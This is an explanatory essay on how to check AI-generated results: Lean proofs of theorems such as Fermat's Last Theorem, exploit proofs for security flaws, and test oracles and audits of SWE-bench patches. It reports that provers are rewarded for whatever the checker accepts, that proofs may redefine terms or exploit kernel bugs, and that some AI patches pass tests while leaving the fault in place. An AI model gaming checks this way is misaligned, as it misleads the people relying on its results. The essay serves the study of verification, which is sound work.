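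A mistake that makes a statement false is fairly harmless, because someone will try to prove it, fail, and look for the reason. The dangerous mistakes are those that make a statement easier to prove. For example, if a statement labelled Fermat's Last Theorem mistakenly required both n ≥ 3 and n < 3, no number would satisfy both conditions, so the statement would be vacuously true and a trivial proof would compile. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns of two related problems. A complicated statement may be labelled the Riemann hypothesis without actually stating it, and because Lean lets users redefine even the natural numbers, a statement can look right but mean something else.

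### Four questions for AI-generated code

Buzzard's guide lists four questions to ask about Lean code before believing that it proves what its authors claim. Does the formal statement match the one in the paper? Does the code compile? Does it prove the theorem as stated? Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel? The last three are largely jobs for a computer.

A reader must still check that the formal statement matches the informal one, and how much work this takes depends on the definitions the statement uses. Many are in the Mathlib library, which Hales puts at nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, and people have checked these carefully. If a statement uses only notions from Mathlib, a mathematician may have just a few lines to read, and learning to read them does not take long. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, reports that about ten hours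 of classes enabled him to check later that an AI had formalised his papers correctly, though he was probably the worst student in the class. This is one person's experience, with theorems he knew very well.

The classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics, is at the other extreme. The company Axiom announced that its AI system had proved it in Lean. The theorem lists all the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of finite symmetry. The list consists of infinite families and 26 "sporadic" groups that belong to none of them. Mathlib lacks definitions for most of the sporadic groups, so the file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that give the statement its meaning. In November 2026, Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked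 the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

He considers the proof by Axiom's system the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If the code had defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list. The statement would then be false, and no proof would compile. But a definition loose enough to let extra groups onto the list would make the theorem easier to prove, so only reading the code would catch that error.

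In one proposed formalisation, just stating the Hodge conjecture, an unsolved problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. Later work will also build on definitions like these. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, seven Lean experts (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) are sympathetic to the goal but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. They object in particular to calls to do it as fast as possible.

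A paper and its code can also be about different theorems. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an internal model on 372 mathematical problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The company had given the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). Buzzard says "around 45%" of the papers have Lean code, which would be about 325, but he also refers to 290 theorems with Lean code, which is 40% of 722. The figures might differ because one counts papers and the other counts theorems.

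For about 38 of the 290 papers, roughly one in eight, the code doesn't state the main theorem. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a commutative algebra problem open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI supplied some Lean code with each paper and did not claim that the code always covered the main theorem. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published while some of the formalisations were still unfinished. Still, a reader who sees a famous conjecture alongside verified code will naturally assume that the code verifies the conjecture.

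### Running the check properly

Compiling someone else's Lean code can be difficult because Lean changes every month, and a file that compiles on its author's machine may fail on another. The Lean community therefore asks authors for a complete project that records the exact versions of Lean and its libraries. Even then, the code may be too large for an ordinary computer to compile. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company he could not vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile, and it lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. In principle anyone can repeat the check, but few people own such a machine.

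Whether compiled code really proves the theorem as stated depends on how far one trusts the person or system that wrote it. Lean's developers explain this in *Validating a Lean Proof*, a chapter of the Lean Language Reference. They call a proof attempt honest if its aim is to create a valid proof, however many mistakes it contains. They call it malicious if it goes out of its way to mislead the user or exploit a bug, and they put all unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this class. This makes sense even for an AI with no intention to deceive, because training rewards a prover for whatever the installed checker accepts. The developers describe four checks, each stricter than the one before:

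1. While a person works in the editor, blue ticks appear beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. This catches unfinished proofs and faulty tactics. But the ticks appear even if some earlier theorem, on which this one depends, contains `sorry`.
2. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom behind a theorem, including those it inherits from earlier theorems. Any placeholder shows up here, as does any axiom that the author has added.
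3. The program `lean4checker` takes the finished proofs from storage and runs them through the kernel again. This catches code that has slipped a theorem into Lean's records without a check.
4. The program `comparator` also guards against code that changes what the statement means or tampers with the reader's computer.

To use comparator, the reader writes the intended statement in a separate file, called the challenge. The program builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where hostile code can do no damage, and exports the result. Outside the sandbox, it replays the proof through the kernel and checks that the theorem proved is the one in the challenge. The reader also supplies a list of permitted axioms, normally the standard three, according to the program's documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index. A submitter can no longer benefit from redefining the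 natural numbers, because the reader's file fixes what the statement means.

An earlier version of *Validating a Lean Proof* reserved comparator for high-risk settings such as competitions with large prizes. The current version recommends it whenever a proof might be malicious, which the developers define to include any AI-written proof that nobody has reviewed. Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems already accepts solutions based only on comparator's check.

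The trusted base still consists of Lean's logic, the kernel, comparator, the sandbox and the statement in the challenge file. Thousands of people use the same logic and software, so there is a good chance that someone will find a fault in either. But the statement may be new each time, and perhaps only one person has read it.

The kernel sometimes has faults, and Lean's creator describes one that his team fixed in July 2026 (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). Buzzard's last question is about such faults, and the remedy is to run the same proof through kernels that different people wrote. Lean now ships with four additional kernels and a single command that runs them all (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of the four comes with a proof, checked in Lean, that it will never accept a contradiction, assuming that the underlying set theory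 is consistent and the compiler works.

Machine checks and reading can give very different results. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies Buzzard's questions to 26 Lean files cited on that website, whose author is an AI model. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, though two of the files had stopped compiling under the newest version of Lean and needed repairs. But on thirteen occasions, the site's pages had claimed more than the files proved. No kernel could have caught these errors, because they were in the prose. AI agents did the reading, so the count may be off, and the site was auditing itself.

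### Long proofs of short statements

The four questions all have good answers for Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which the company announced in September 2026. A team of agents running its model Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, more than five times the size of Mathlib. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the proof has about 10.5 million lines excluding automatically generated boilerplate, and the final theorem depends on 29,511 other theorems. People occasionally suggested priorities but wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the goal.

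A reader has to read little more than that line. Mathlib's maintainers have checked its statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, and comparator confirmed that Claude's theorem matches that statement. The proof uses only the three standard axioms, and nanoda, an independently written kernel, also accepted it. After compiling the code, Buzzard concluded that it proves the theorem "with no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics".

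The intermediate theorems don't need the same attention. Claude's agents usually checked that a statement was true before trying to prove it, and they caught several false ones this way. This saved time but didn't affect the soundness of the result, because the kernel would have rejected any proof of a false statement. An odd or badly named intermediate definition doesn't make the final theorem any less true either, as long as the definition doesn't appear in the final statement. A reader may therefore have less to check in the 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem than in the classification of finite simple groups, with its 5,600 lines of definitions.

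The generalised Riemann hypothesis has an even longer proof. The original hypothesis, from 1859, implies that a known estimate of the number of primes up to n has an error not much larger than the square root of n. The generalised version extends the hypothesis to a family of related functions. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November 2026 that he had used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised version in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Mathlib contains a vetted statement of the original hypothesis, which readers can use for comparison in this most famous case.

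Aaronson also observes that, up to that date, nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had failed. OpenAI's release fits the pattern, since the three papers it withdrew within a day had no Lean code. But this is weak statistical evidence. If the 290 theorems are counted as separate papers, about 430 papers had no code, so three withdrawals is a rate of 0.7%. If Lean code made no difference, one would expect about two withdrawals among the 290, with about a 13% chance of none. Buzzard attributes all three withdrawals to a sign error, so they also may not be independent. The way the check works is a better reason to believe the checked theorems.

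### When the formal proof is not the written proof

An AI-generated result often consists of a paper for people to read and a formal proof for a computer to check. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the formal proof does not necessarily show that the paper is correct.

The term "autoformalisation" is used for two different tasks. In the first, the AI receives a theorem already stated correctly in Lean, along with a written proof, and has to produce a formal proof that Lean accepts. In the second, it has to translate the whole text faithfully, including every definition, lemma and step of the argument. People usually ask for the first but describe the result as if it were the second. An AI doing the first task uses the written proof as a guide and revises its code until it compiles, but nothing in this process compares the formal argument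 with the written one. If the written proof is wrong, the AI has to depart from it to succeed.

Bastounis and colleagues show this happening with a school-level example. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. The claim is that p(x) ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1, which is true, because

p(x) = (x − 1)² × (x + 1),

where the square is never negative and x + 1 is not negative in this range. They gave GPT-6 Astra a "proof" with the factors the wrong way round, (x − 1) × (x + 1)². That is a different polynomial (at x = 0 it equals −1, whereas p(0) = 1), and x − 1 is negative for every x below 1, so the argument fails twice over. Asked to write this argument in Lean, the model found the right factors and returned a valid proof. The theorem is now certified, while the argument that the user submitted is as wrong as before.

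They then compared OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations with its Lean code. These equations describe how fluids flow. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that a smooth solution can blow up in finite time under a suitable outside force. One lemma in the paper concerns an equation NG = F, where F is a smooth periodic function of two variables with average zero, N is a derivative in a fixed direction, and G is the solution. The paper bounds G and its derivatives up to order m in terms of F and its derivatives up to order m + 4. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs derivatives of F up to order m + 5, so it is weaker.

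The Lean proof needs the extra derivative because it differs from the paper's proof. Both proofs break F into waves, each with a frequency k, and must show that a sum over all frequencies is finite. In the paper, the terms of this sum shrink like 1/|k|³, which is just enough in two dimensions. The number of frequencies of size about r grows in proportion to r, so the sum behaves like the sum of 1/r², which is finite. The Lean proof uses a general-purpose lemma whose terms shrink like 1/|k|⁴, which requires one more derivative. The Lean code also differs from the paper in the part of the proof that shows two solutions are identical, where it uses different inequalities and reaches a different bound.

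Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they do not claim that OpenAI's paper contains an error. But they conclude that the paper's own lemmas and arguments still need ordinary peer review.

If the formal statement is faithful, any valid formal proof of it makes it a theorem, whether or not the proof resembles someone's write-up, just as any valid witness would do for the greatest common divisor. For a reader who only wants to know whether Navier–Stokes solutions can blow up, it seems to me that the resemblance doesn't matter.

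 The Lean proof got to the final theorem with the weaker lemma, so the weaker lemma was enough.

The reply does not help a reader who wants anything else from the paper. Another mathematician may need the bound with m + 4 derivatives for a different problem and would cite the paper for it, but no kernel has checked that bound. Nor has a kernel checked any remark, corollary or method that appears only in the prose. The reply also depends on a faithful statement, which about 38 of OpenAI's theorems lacked.

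Translating the Lean proof back into English would not be enough, because someone would then have to check the translation. Bastounis and colleagues prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose, as a faithful translation must, is in general harder than deciding whether a computer program ever stops. Their result is about all possible texts, so it doesn't rule out resolving the ambiguities in a particular one, just as people routinely prove that particular programs stop.

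Mathematicians can also narrow the gap by specifying more of the formal statements themselves. Taylor distinguishes full autoformalisation, which he uses to check quickly that a theorem is correct, from a version where a person guides the definitions and statements and the AI writes the rest. A paper of more than 100 pages in his field typically divides into five or six largely separate parts, and he uses formal verification to set checkpoints along the way. If a person has confirmed that the formal statement of each part matches the written one, readers can rely on each result, not only the last. The formal proof of a part may still differ from the written one.

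## What does a working exploit prove about a security claim?

Someone who reports a security flaw claims that a certain input makes a program do something it should never do. The input itself, the proof of concept, is a natural certificate, and the recipient checks it by running it:

1. The recipient builds the exact version of the program that the report names.
2. The recipient runs the program on the supplied input in an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine.
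3. A detector reports whether the forbidden event happened.

The detector is often a sanitizer, a set of extra checks that the compiler inserts wherever the program could mishandle memory. If a program sets aside room for 100 characters and some input makes it read a 101st, it might ordinarily keep running. With a sanitizer, it stops at once and prints the error's type and location. Memory errors can let an attacker read secrets or take control of a program. They account for more than 70% of high-severity flaws in reports by Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, according to *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025).

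Finding such an input is much harder than running it, which usually takes seconds. Wang and colleagues cite research in which human experts needed about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report. Fuzzing, which runs a program on many random inputs, took a median of 324 days to expose flaws in open-source projects that Google tests continuously.

The recipient still has to run the exploit, because a recording of a crash on the author's machine is only testimony. The recipient must also trust the compiler, the detector and the isolated environment, and trust that the forbidden event was specified correctly. A sanitizer, for example, detects violations of memory rules. A messaging program that shows one customer another customer's messages may not violate any of those rules, so that flaw needs a different detector.

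A successful run of an exploit proves that this version of the program, built this way, has a flaw. It doesn't show whether this is the reported flaw, whether an attacker could reach it, how much harm it could do, or whether the program has other flaws.

### Matching the crash to the claim

Wang and colleagues faced the first of these gaps when they built CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known flaws from 188 open-source projects. An AI agent receives a project's code from just before the developers fixed a flaw, along with a short description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it. An input that crashes the program might have hit some other flaw, so the benchmark requires the input to set off the sanitizer in the version before the fix but not in the version after. For each flaw, the researchers searched the project's history for the exact change that fixed it, so a difference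 in behaviour between the two versions points to that change.

An input that crashes both versions scores zero, but it may be more valuable than one that passes, because either the fix was incomplete or the agent found a different flaw. Wang and colleagues examined these cases and found 17 incomplete fixes (18 in the paper's abstract) and 10 flaws that nobody had reported. According to CyberGym's project page, those 10 had been in the code for an average of 969 days.

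The researchers also gave agents the latest code of 431 projects with no description of any flaw. GPT-5 triggered 56 crashes, which led to 22 confirmed new flaws, and the older GPT-4.1 triggered 16, which led to 7. The number of crashes is a poor estimate of the number of findings, because many inputs can set off the same flaw and some crashes turn out not to matter.

Scores on the main task have risen quickly. The best result in the paper was 22%, from GPT-5 with extended reasoning. Tech Jack Solutions, a website that collects published results, lists 67% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 83.1% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic reported in April 2026. The paper's scores come from a sample of 300 tasks and the Mythos score from all 1,507, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Epoch AI, a research group, notes many of the benchmarks people first used to compare the hacking abilities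 of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were nearly saturated. A successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), requires agents to find, prove and repair 920 flaws from 139 projects.

### From a crash to an attack

In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 spent two weeks looking for flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser. It reported its first flaw after twenty minutes, and three Anthropic researchers checked it and sent it to Mozilla. By then, the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla then asked for everything in bulk, including crashes that might have nothing to do with security.

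Anthropic sent 112 reports. Mozilla confirmed 22 vulnerabilities, about 20% of the total, and rated 14 of them high-severity. The other 90 reports were not necessarily false, because they described test cases that Mozilla could run. But a crash is not always a security problem, and Mozilla had asked to see the doubtful ones. The 20% therefore reflects how often a Firefox crash is a security problem more than how often the model reported a crash that didn't exist. According to SC Media, Mozilla said the small test cases in the reports let its team verify and reproduce each issue quickly.

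Rating severity takes more judgement. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, Mozilla's engineers rate a flaw high if ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger it, moderate if the victim would have to do something unusual and complicated, and low if it causes mere annoyance, such as a safe browser crash. Of 271 flaws that Mythos Preview found and Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, the engineers rated 180 high, 80 moderate and 11 low.

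The 180 flaws don't each give an attacker a way to take over someone's computer. The engineers generally don't build an attack to test whether a flaw can be exploited. They rate a flaw high when the sanitizer reports certain kinds of memory error, on the assumption that a determined attacker could exploit any of them. This makes sense for people whose job is to fix flaws, because it saves time and errs on the side of caution. But Firefox runs each website's code in a sandbox, a process with few privileges, and an attacker usually needs to chain several flaws together to get out.

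Some of the test cases start halfway along such a chain. To look for ways out of the sandbox, Mozilla lets the model alter Firefox's own code, as long as the altered code runs only inside the sandbox. This simulates an attacker who has already broken in by some other route. A successful run proves that an attacker can escape the sandbox if they already control the sandboxed process. That is useful to know, and Mozilla's bounty programme has similar rules, but a reader who missed the condition would greatly overestimate the danger.

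Fuzzers usually test a program through a harness, a small piece of code that passes inputs directly to one component. If an input triggers a flaw in the component but the full program would have rejected that input earlier, the flaw is still real, but an attacker may have no way to reach it.

An exploit in the narrower sense, an attack that gains something for the attacker, is a stronger certificate. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 could turn the flaws it had reported into exploits that read and write a file on the target machine. It succeeded with two of the flaws after several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000. Both exploits worked only in a test environment from which the researchers had removed the sandbox and other protections. The exploits did access files there, but according to Anthropic, Firefox's other defences would have stopped them.

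A failed attempt to exploit a flaw does not show that the flaw is harmless, because failure partly reflects the skill of whoever made the attempt. In the *ExploitGym* benchmark, an agent receives an input that triggers a flaw and has to extend it into a working exploit. Mythos Preview succeeded in 157 of 898 cases, or 17%, and GPT-5.5 in 120. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a specialised security model that scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). The model also reproduced 1,724 flaws in Linux and built working exploits for 948 of them, whereas an earlier OpenAI model had built 166 with the same tools.

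GPT-6 Cyber produced reproducible tests for 81 new Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high-severity. It also showed that 30 known issues were more serious than people had thought. A working exploit thus establishes a flaw's minimum severity, and a better attacker could still show that the flaw is more severe.

### Proofs and patches in the AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, tested whether AI systems could find flaws in real open-source software and repair them without human help. In the final, seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours on projects in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analysed the competition using its database and the teams' code. The systems could earn points in four ways:

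| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability: an input that triggers a flaw | 1 to 2 |
| Patch: a repair that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| Verdict on whether an automated warning about the code is valid | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle: a link between findings about the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

Patches were worth the most because they solve the developer's problem, while a proof of vulnerability only demonstrates it. For the first three types, a last-minute submission earned half as much as an immediate one. Inaccuracy also reduced a system's score for a challenge, by almost nothing if it was right 90% of the time and by 13% if it was right 40% of the time. This penalty decided second place. Theori's system had about 227 points before penalties and Trail of Bits's had 220, but Theori lost 16 for inaccurate submissions and finished third. Team Atlanta won with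 393.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43. The systems therefore patched 80% of the flaws they found. DARPA gives this figure as 68%, which is the share of all 63 planted flaws. The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems patched 12.

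Some of the planted flaws were relatively easy to find. An ordinary fuzzer that Zhang and colleagues ran under laboratory conditions found 34 of the 63. The organisers had meant some of the easier flaws to test patching rather than discovery. But the systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, and Zhang and colleagues credit language models for most of that advantage.

The competition also showed that a checker can miss a valid proof. One planted flaw crashed the program only on the second run. The organisers ran each input 100 times, but some systems tested their inputs once, saw no crash and threw away valid proofs. Another flaw required a different sanitizer from the usual one, and only one team's system handled it. A run without a crash is therefore weak evidence that a report is false.

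A real crash can also support a false report. The organisers sent 13 automated warnings about possible flaws, 5 of them invalid. Team Atlanta's system marked a warning as valid if it could match the warning to a crash it had already produced, and it matched two of the invalid ones. The inputs did crash the program, but not because of anything the warnings described.

Patches are harder to certify because a patch is supposed to stop any input from triggering the flaw, and each run tests only one. The organisers therefore tested each patch against the proofs of vulnerability from all seven teams, so that a rival's input could expose an incomplete repair. A patch also had to leave the program working.

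To see how much automatic checks miss, Zhang and colleagues had two simpler agents write patches using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. They kept the patches that compiled, stopped the original input from triggering the flaw and passed the functional tests. Two reviewers then read each patch and found that 20 of the 53 by Claude Code, a general coding agent, were wrong, as were 26 of the 57 by a specialised security agent.

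Some of these patches suppressed the crash and left its cause in place. When a flaw made a program loop forever, a common mistake was to cap the number of repetitions without repairing the logic. Other patches fixed one path to the flaw but missed another, or changed the program's behaviour in ways that no test covered, such as producing the wrong colours at the edges of an image. Newer models may well make fewer of these mistakes, but the automatic checks would still miss the ones they made.

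### When the public cannot see the certificate

Even an ordinary proof of concept usually stays secret for a while. Mozilla normally keeps its detailed reports private for several months after it ships a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. Until then, the public has to trust Mozilla's account of the flaw. Outsiders can check that account later, when most users have the fix.

Publishing is more awkward in cryptography, because a weakness may lie in mathematics that thousands of products share, but researchers can publish everything when no deployed product is at risk. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) presented two attacks that its researchers had found using Mythos Preview, neither of which affects systems in use. One weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. This attack came with code that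 recovers secret keys from a deliberately weakened version of HAWK in a few hours, so anyone can run it to check that it works. The other attack applies to a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. It would take about 2^89 operations, far too many to carry out, so readers have to check the analysis instead.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies released no code or analysis, named no algorithms, and are withholding their methods. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rest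 on different mathematics.

Two days earlier, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had confirmed the discovery (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid," and said it concerns algorithms in current use. The centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse declined to name the algorithms and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the US National Security Agency (NSA).

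The public is trusting two companies, the US agencies they informed, and a British agency that heard about the result from the Americans, and these are not three independent checks. The British confirmation is strong evidence if British cryptographers reproduced the result themselves, but it adds little if they relied on an American assessment. The word "separately" doesn't establish independent confirmation either, because the statement doesn't specify whether the two companies found the same weakness or different ones.

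The official descriptions of the danger also differ. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) points out that an NSA notice on 2 December called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", while a statement the same day by the NSA and two other agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The two may be compatible, since a flaw can endanger state secrets even if ordinary criminals can't exploit it, which is roughly how Whitehouse described it. But outsiders can't check that without knowing what the flaw is.

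In principle the companies could publish a certificate and still withhold their methods, just as someone who has factored a very large number can release only the factors. They have not published one, perhaps with good reason, since a demonstration would probably reveal which algorithm is affected. A demonstration may also be impossible if the weakness reduces the computation needed for an attack, but not enough to make the attack practical, as with the AES result.

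Outsiders can at least see how the people with access behave. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up their switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, and the NSA has urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to accelerate theirs. These steps are expensive, which suggests that the companies and the NSA believe what they are saying, though they could still be wrong about the mathematics.

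The recommended response doesn't depend much on whether they are right. The British agency already wanted organisations to move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030 because of the risk from future quantum computers, and it has not changed that date. An organisation that switches now will have done necessary work early, even if the December findings turn out to be less serious than they sound.

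## What can a test decide when nobody knows the right answer?

A crash is a fault in almost any program, so a sanitizer can report one regardless of what the program is for. Most wrong answers come without a crash. Code that estimates the effect of a drug or the mass of a star prints a number whether or not it has a bug, and checking that number may be as hard as the original problem. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, after the test oracle, which is whatever means a tester has of deciding if an output is correct. Barr, Harman and colleagues recount in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015) that early writers on testing called some programs "non-testable" because people write them to find an answer they don't already have, which is also true of much research code.

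Barr and colleagues distinguish four sources of a verdict:

- A specified oracle comes from a formal statement of what the program should do. For a stack of items in memory, it might state that adding an item and then removing one leaves the stack as it was.
- A derived oracle comes from some other material, such as a manual or an earlier version. If the new version of a payroll program is only supposed to be faster, the old version's payslips can serve as its oracle.
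- An implicit oracle relies on what is wrong in nearly any program, such as a crash.
- A human oracle is a person who looks at the output, for example to see whether a program has outlined the right region of a medical scan.

AI-made oracles vary in the same way. Of the 83 that *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) reviews, 35 rest mainly on a written description of the intended behaviour and 17 on existing code or tests. Another 17 rest only on the model's own knowledge, which makes them hard to distinguish from a model acting as a judge. Taking the oracle from existing code is risky because a test copied from a faulty program will count the fault as correct.

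### Testing without an answer key

A property-based test checks a property that should hold for every valid input. A generator produces valid inputs at random, and an oracle checks the property on each output. When a check fails, the testing software looks for a smaller input that also fails, so that a person can see what went wrong.

In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write such tests for ten widely used programs. One was cronie, which runs jobs on a schedule. According to its manual, `*/2` for the day of the week means every second day from Sunday, so the job should run on Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday. The agent wrote a 92-line program from the manual, generated random schedules and compared its program's results with cronie's. For `*/2`, cronie also listed midnight on a Monday.

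Even a property that seems safe to require can be mistaken. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) built an agent that tested whether a popular Python library's function for the date of Easter always returns a Sunday. The agent found years in which it did not. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can use a different calendar system, though they agreed that it was confusing.

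Differential testing runs two implementations on the same input and compares the results. Naziri and colleagues' agent ran two functions in the database PostgreSQL on the same range of rows. One listed a value in first place, and the other reported that there was no first value. At least one had to be wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which. If both implementations make the same mistake, the test passes.

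Metamorphic testing needs only one implementation. It runs the program on related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be. Barr and colleagues use the exponential function as an example. A tester who doesn't know e^0.3 or e^−0.3 can still multiply the program's answers for the two and check that the product is 1, up to rounding.

Or suppose a program finds the shortest route between towns on a map of two-way roads. One can drive any route backwards, so the shortest distance from A to D must equal the shortest distance from D to A. Take a map with four roads:

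A–B 1 km, B–D 9 km, A–C 4 km, C–D 3 km.

A faulty program always takes the shortest road to a town it hasn't visited. Going from A to D, it passes through B and reports 1 + 9 = 10 km. Going from D to A, it passes through C and reports 3 + 4 = 7 km. The tester can tell that at least one answer must be wrong without having worked out that the right answer is 7.

The test can also miss this fault. On a map with the roads A–B 1 km, B–E 10 km, E–D 1 km, A–C 2 km and C–D 2 km, the program goes through B and E both from A to D and from D to A, and reports 12 km each time. The test passes, although the route through C is only 4 km. If some of the roads were one-way, a correct program could fail the test.

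### When a score amounts to a proof

Some AI systems search for new results by having a language model propose many candidate programs. A separate program, the evaluator, runs and scores them, and the search keeps the best and builds on them. FunSearch, from Google DeepMind, made the method known in 2023, and AlphaEvolve extended it in 2025. Ding and colleagues count both among the best-audited successes of AI research, because the evaluator, not the model, determines what counts. But what a high score establishes depends on how the evaluator works.

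Matrix multiplication shows the difference. Let the first of two 2×2 matrices have the rows (a, b) and (c, d), and the second the rows (e, f) and (g, h). Their product has four entries, ae + bg, af + bh, ce + dg and cf + dh, which takes eight multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a scheme that needs only seven. Two of its seven products are P = a × (f − h) and Q = (a + b) × h, and adding them gives the top right entry:

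P + Q = af − ah + ah + bh = af + bh.

An evaluator can expand a proposed scheme in this way for all four entries. Each entry has 16 coefficients, one for each way to pair an entry of the first matrix with an entry of the second, so the evaluator compares 4 × 16 = 64 coefficients. If they all match, this proves that the scheme is correct for every pair of matrices. AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, accepted only schemes that were algebraically valid in this sense. AlphaEvolve later found a scheme for 4×4 matrices of complex numbers that takes 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Strassen's scheme twice (7 × 7 = 49). Expanding the new scheme proves that 48 multiplications are enough, but it doesn't rule out a scheme that uses fewer.

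Suppose the evaluator just tries the scheme on some matrices. A faulty scheme that computes af + ch where it should compute af + bh will pass every test in which b and c are equal. If the evaluator instead draws each entry at random from the whole numbers up to a million, the chance that a faulty scheme of this kind passes a given test is at most two in a million. This is because the difference between the right output and the wrong one is a polynomial of degree two, which can't be zero very often unless it is always zero. Most programs don't have this algebraic structure, so random tests don't give the same guarantee for them.

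If the evaluator times the scheme on a particular chip, the score measures the scheme's speed on that chip with those matrices. Many useful evaluators take measurements like this. Ding and colleagues describe Eureka, in which a language model writes the reward code for training another system, and the code is kept only if the training measurably improves. That improvement can't be checked by expanding it into 64 coefficients. AlphaEvolve ranks its candidates with tests made for each task, so one of its results may be a theorem and another a good average score.

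### Patches that pass and are wrong

Most software gets neither an algebraic check nor a formal proof, and its tests have gaps. The best evidence on how much those tests miss comes from SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark built from problems that users reported in open-source Python projects. An AI agent receives the report and the code, then writes a patch. The patch counts as correct if it passes tests the agent has not seen, some for the reported problem and some to check that everything else still works. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that experts vetted.

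Several groups have rechecked patches that passed their tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares many of these audits, including PatchDiff, which covered three AI systems. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes an audit that added tests for code the original tests had missed and tests designed to catch plausible but wrong patches. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) used a model to search for inputs on which patches by Claude Opus 4.8 behaved differently from the developers' fix.

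| Further check | Patches that had passed | Patches that failed it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchDiff, all of the developers' tests | 877 | 68 | 7.8% |
| PatchDiff, comparison with the developers' fix | 877 | 260 | 29.6% |
| *SWE-ABS*, strengthened tests | 11,041 | 2,184 | 19.8% |
| Ma and colleagues, comparison with the developers' fix | 425 | 134 | 31.5% |

(Ma and colleagues give their result as 26.8%, but that is the fall in Claude's score across all 500 tasks, from 85.0% to 58.2%. As a share of the patches that had passed, it is 31.5%.)

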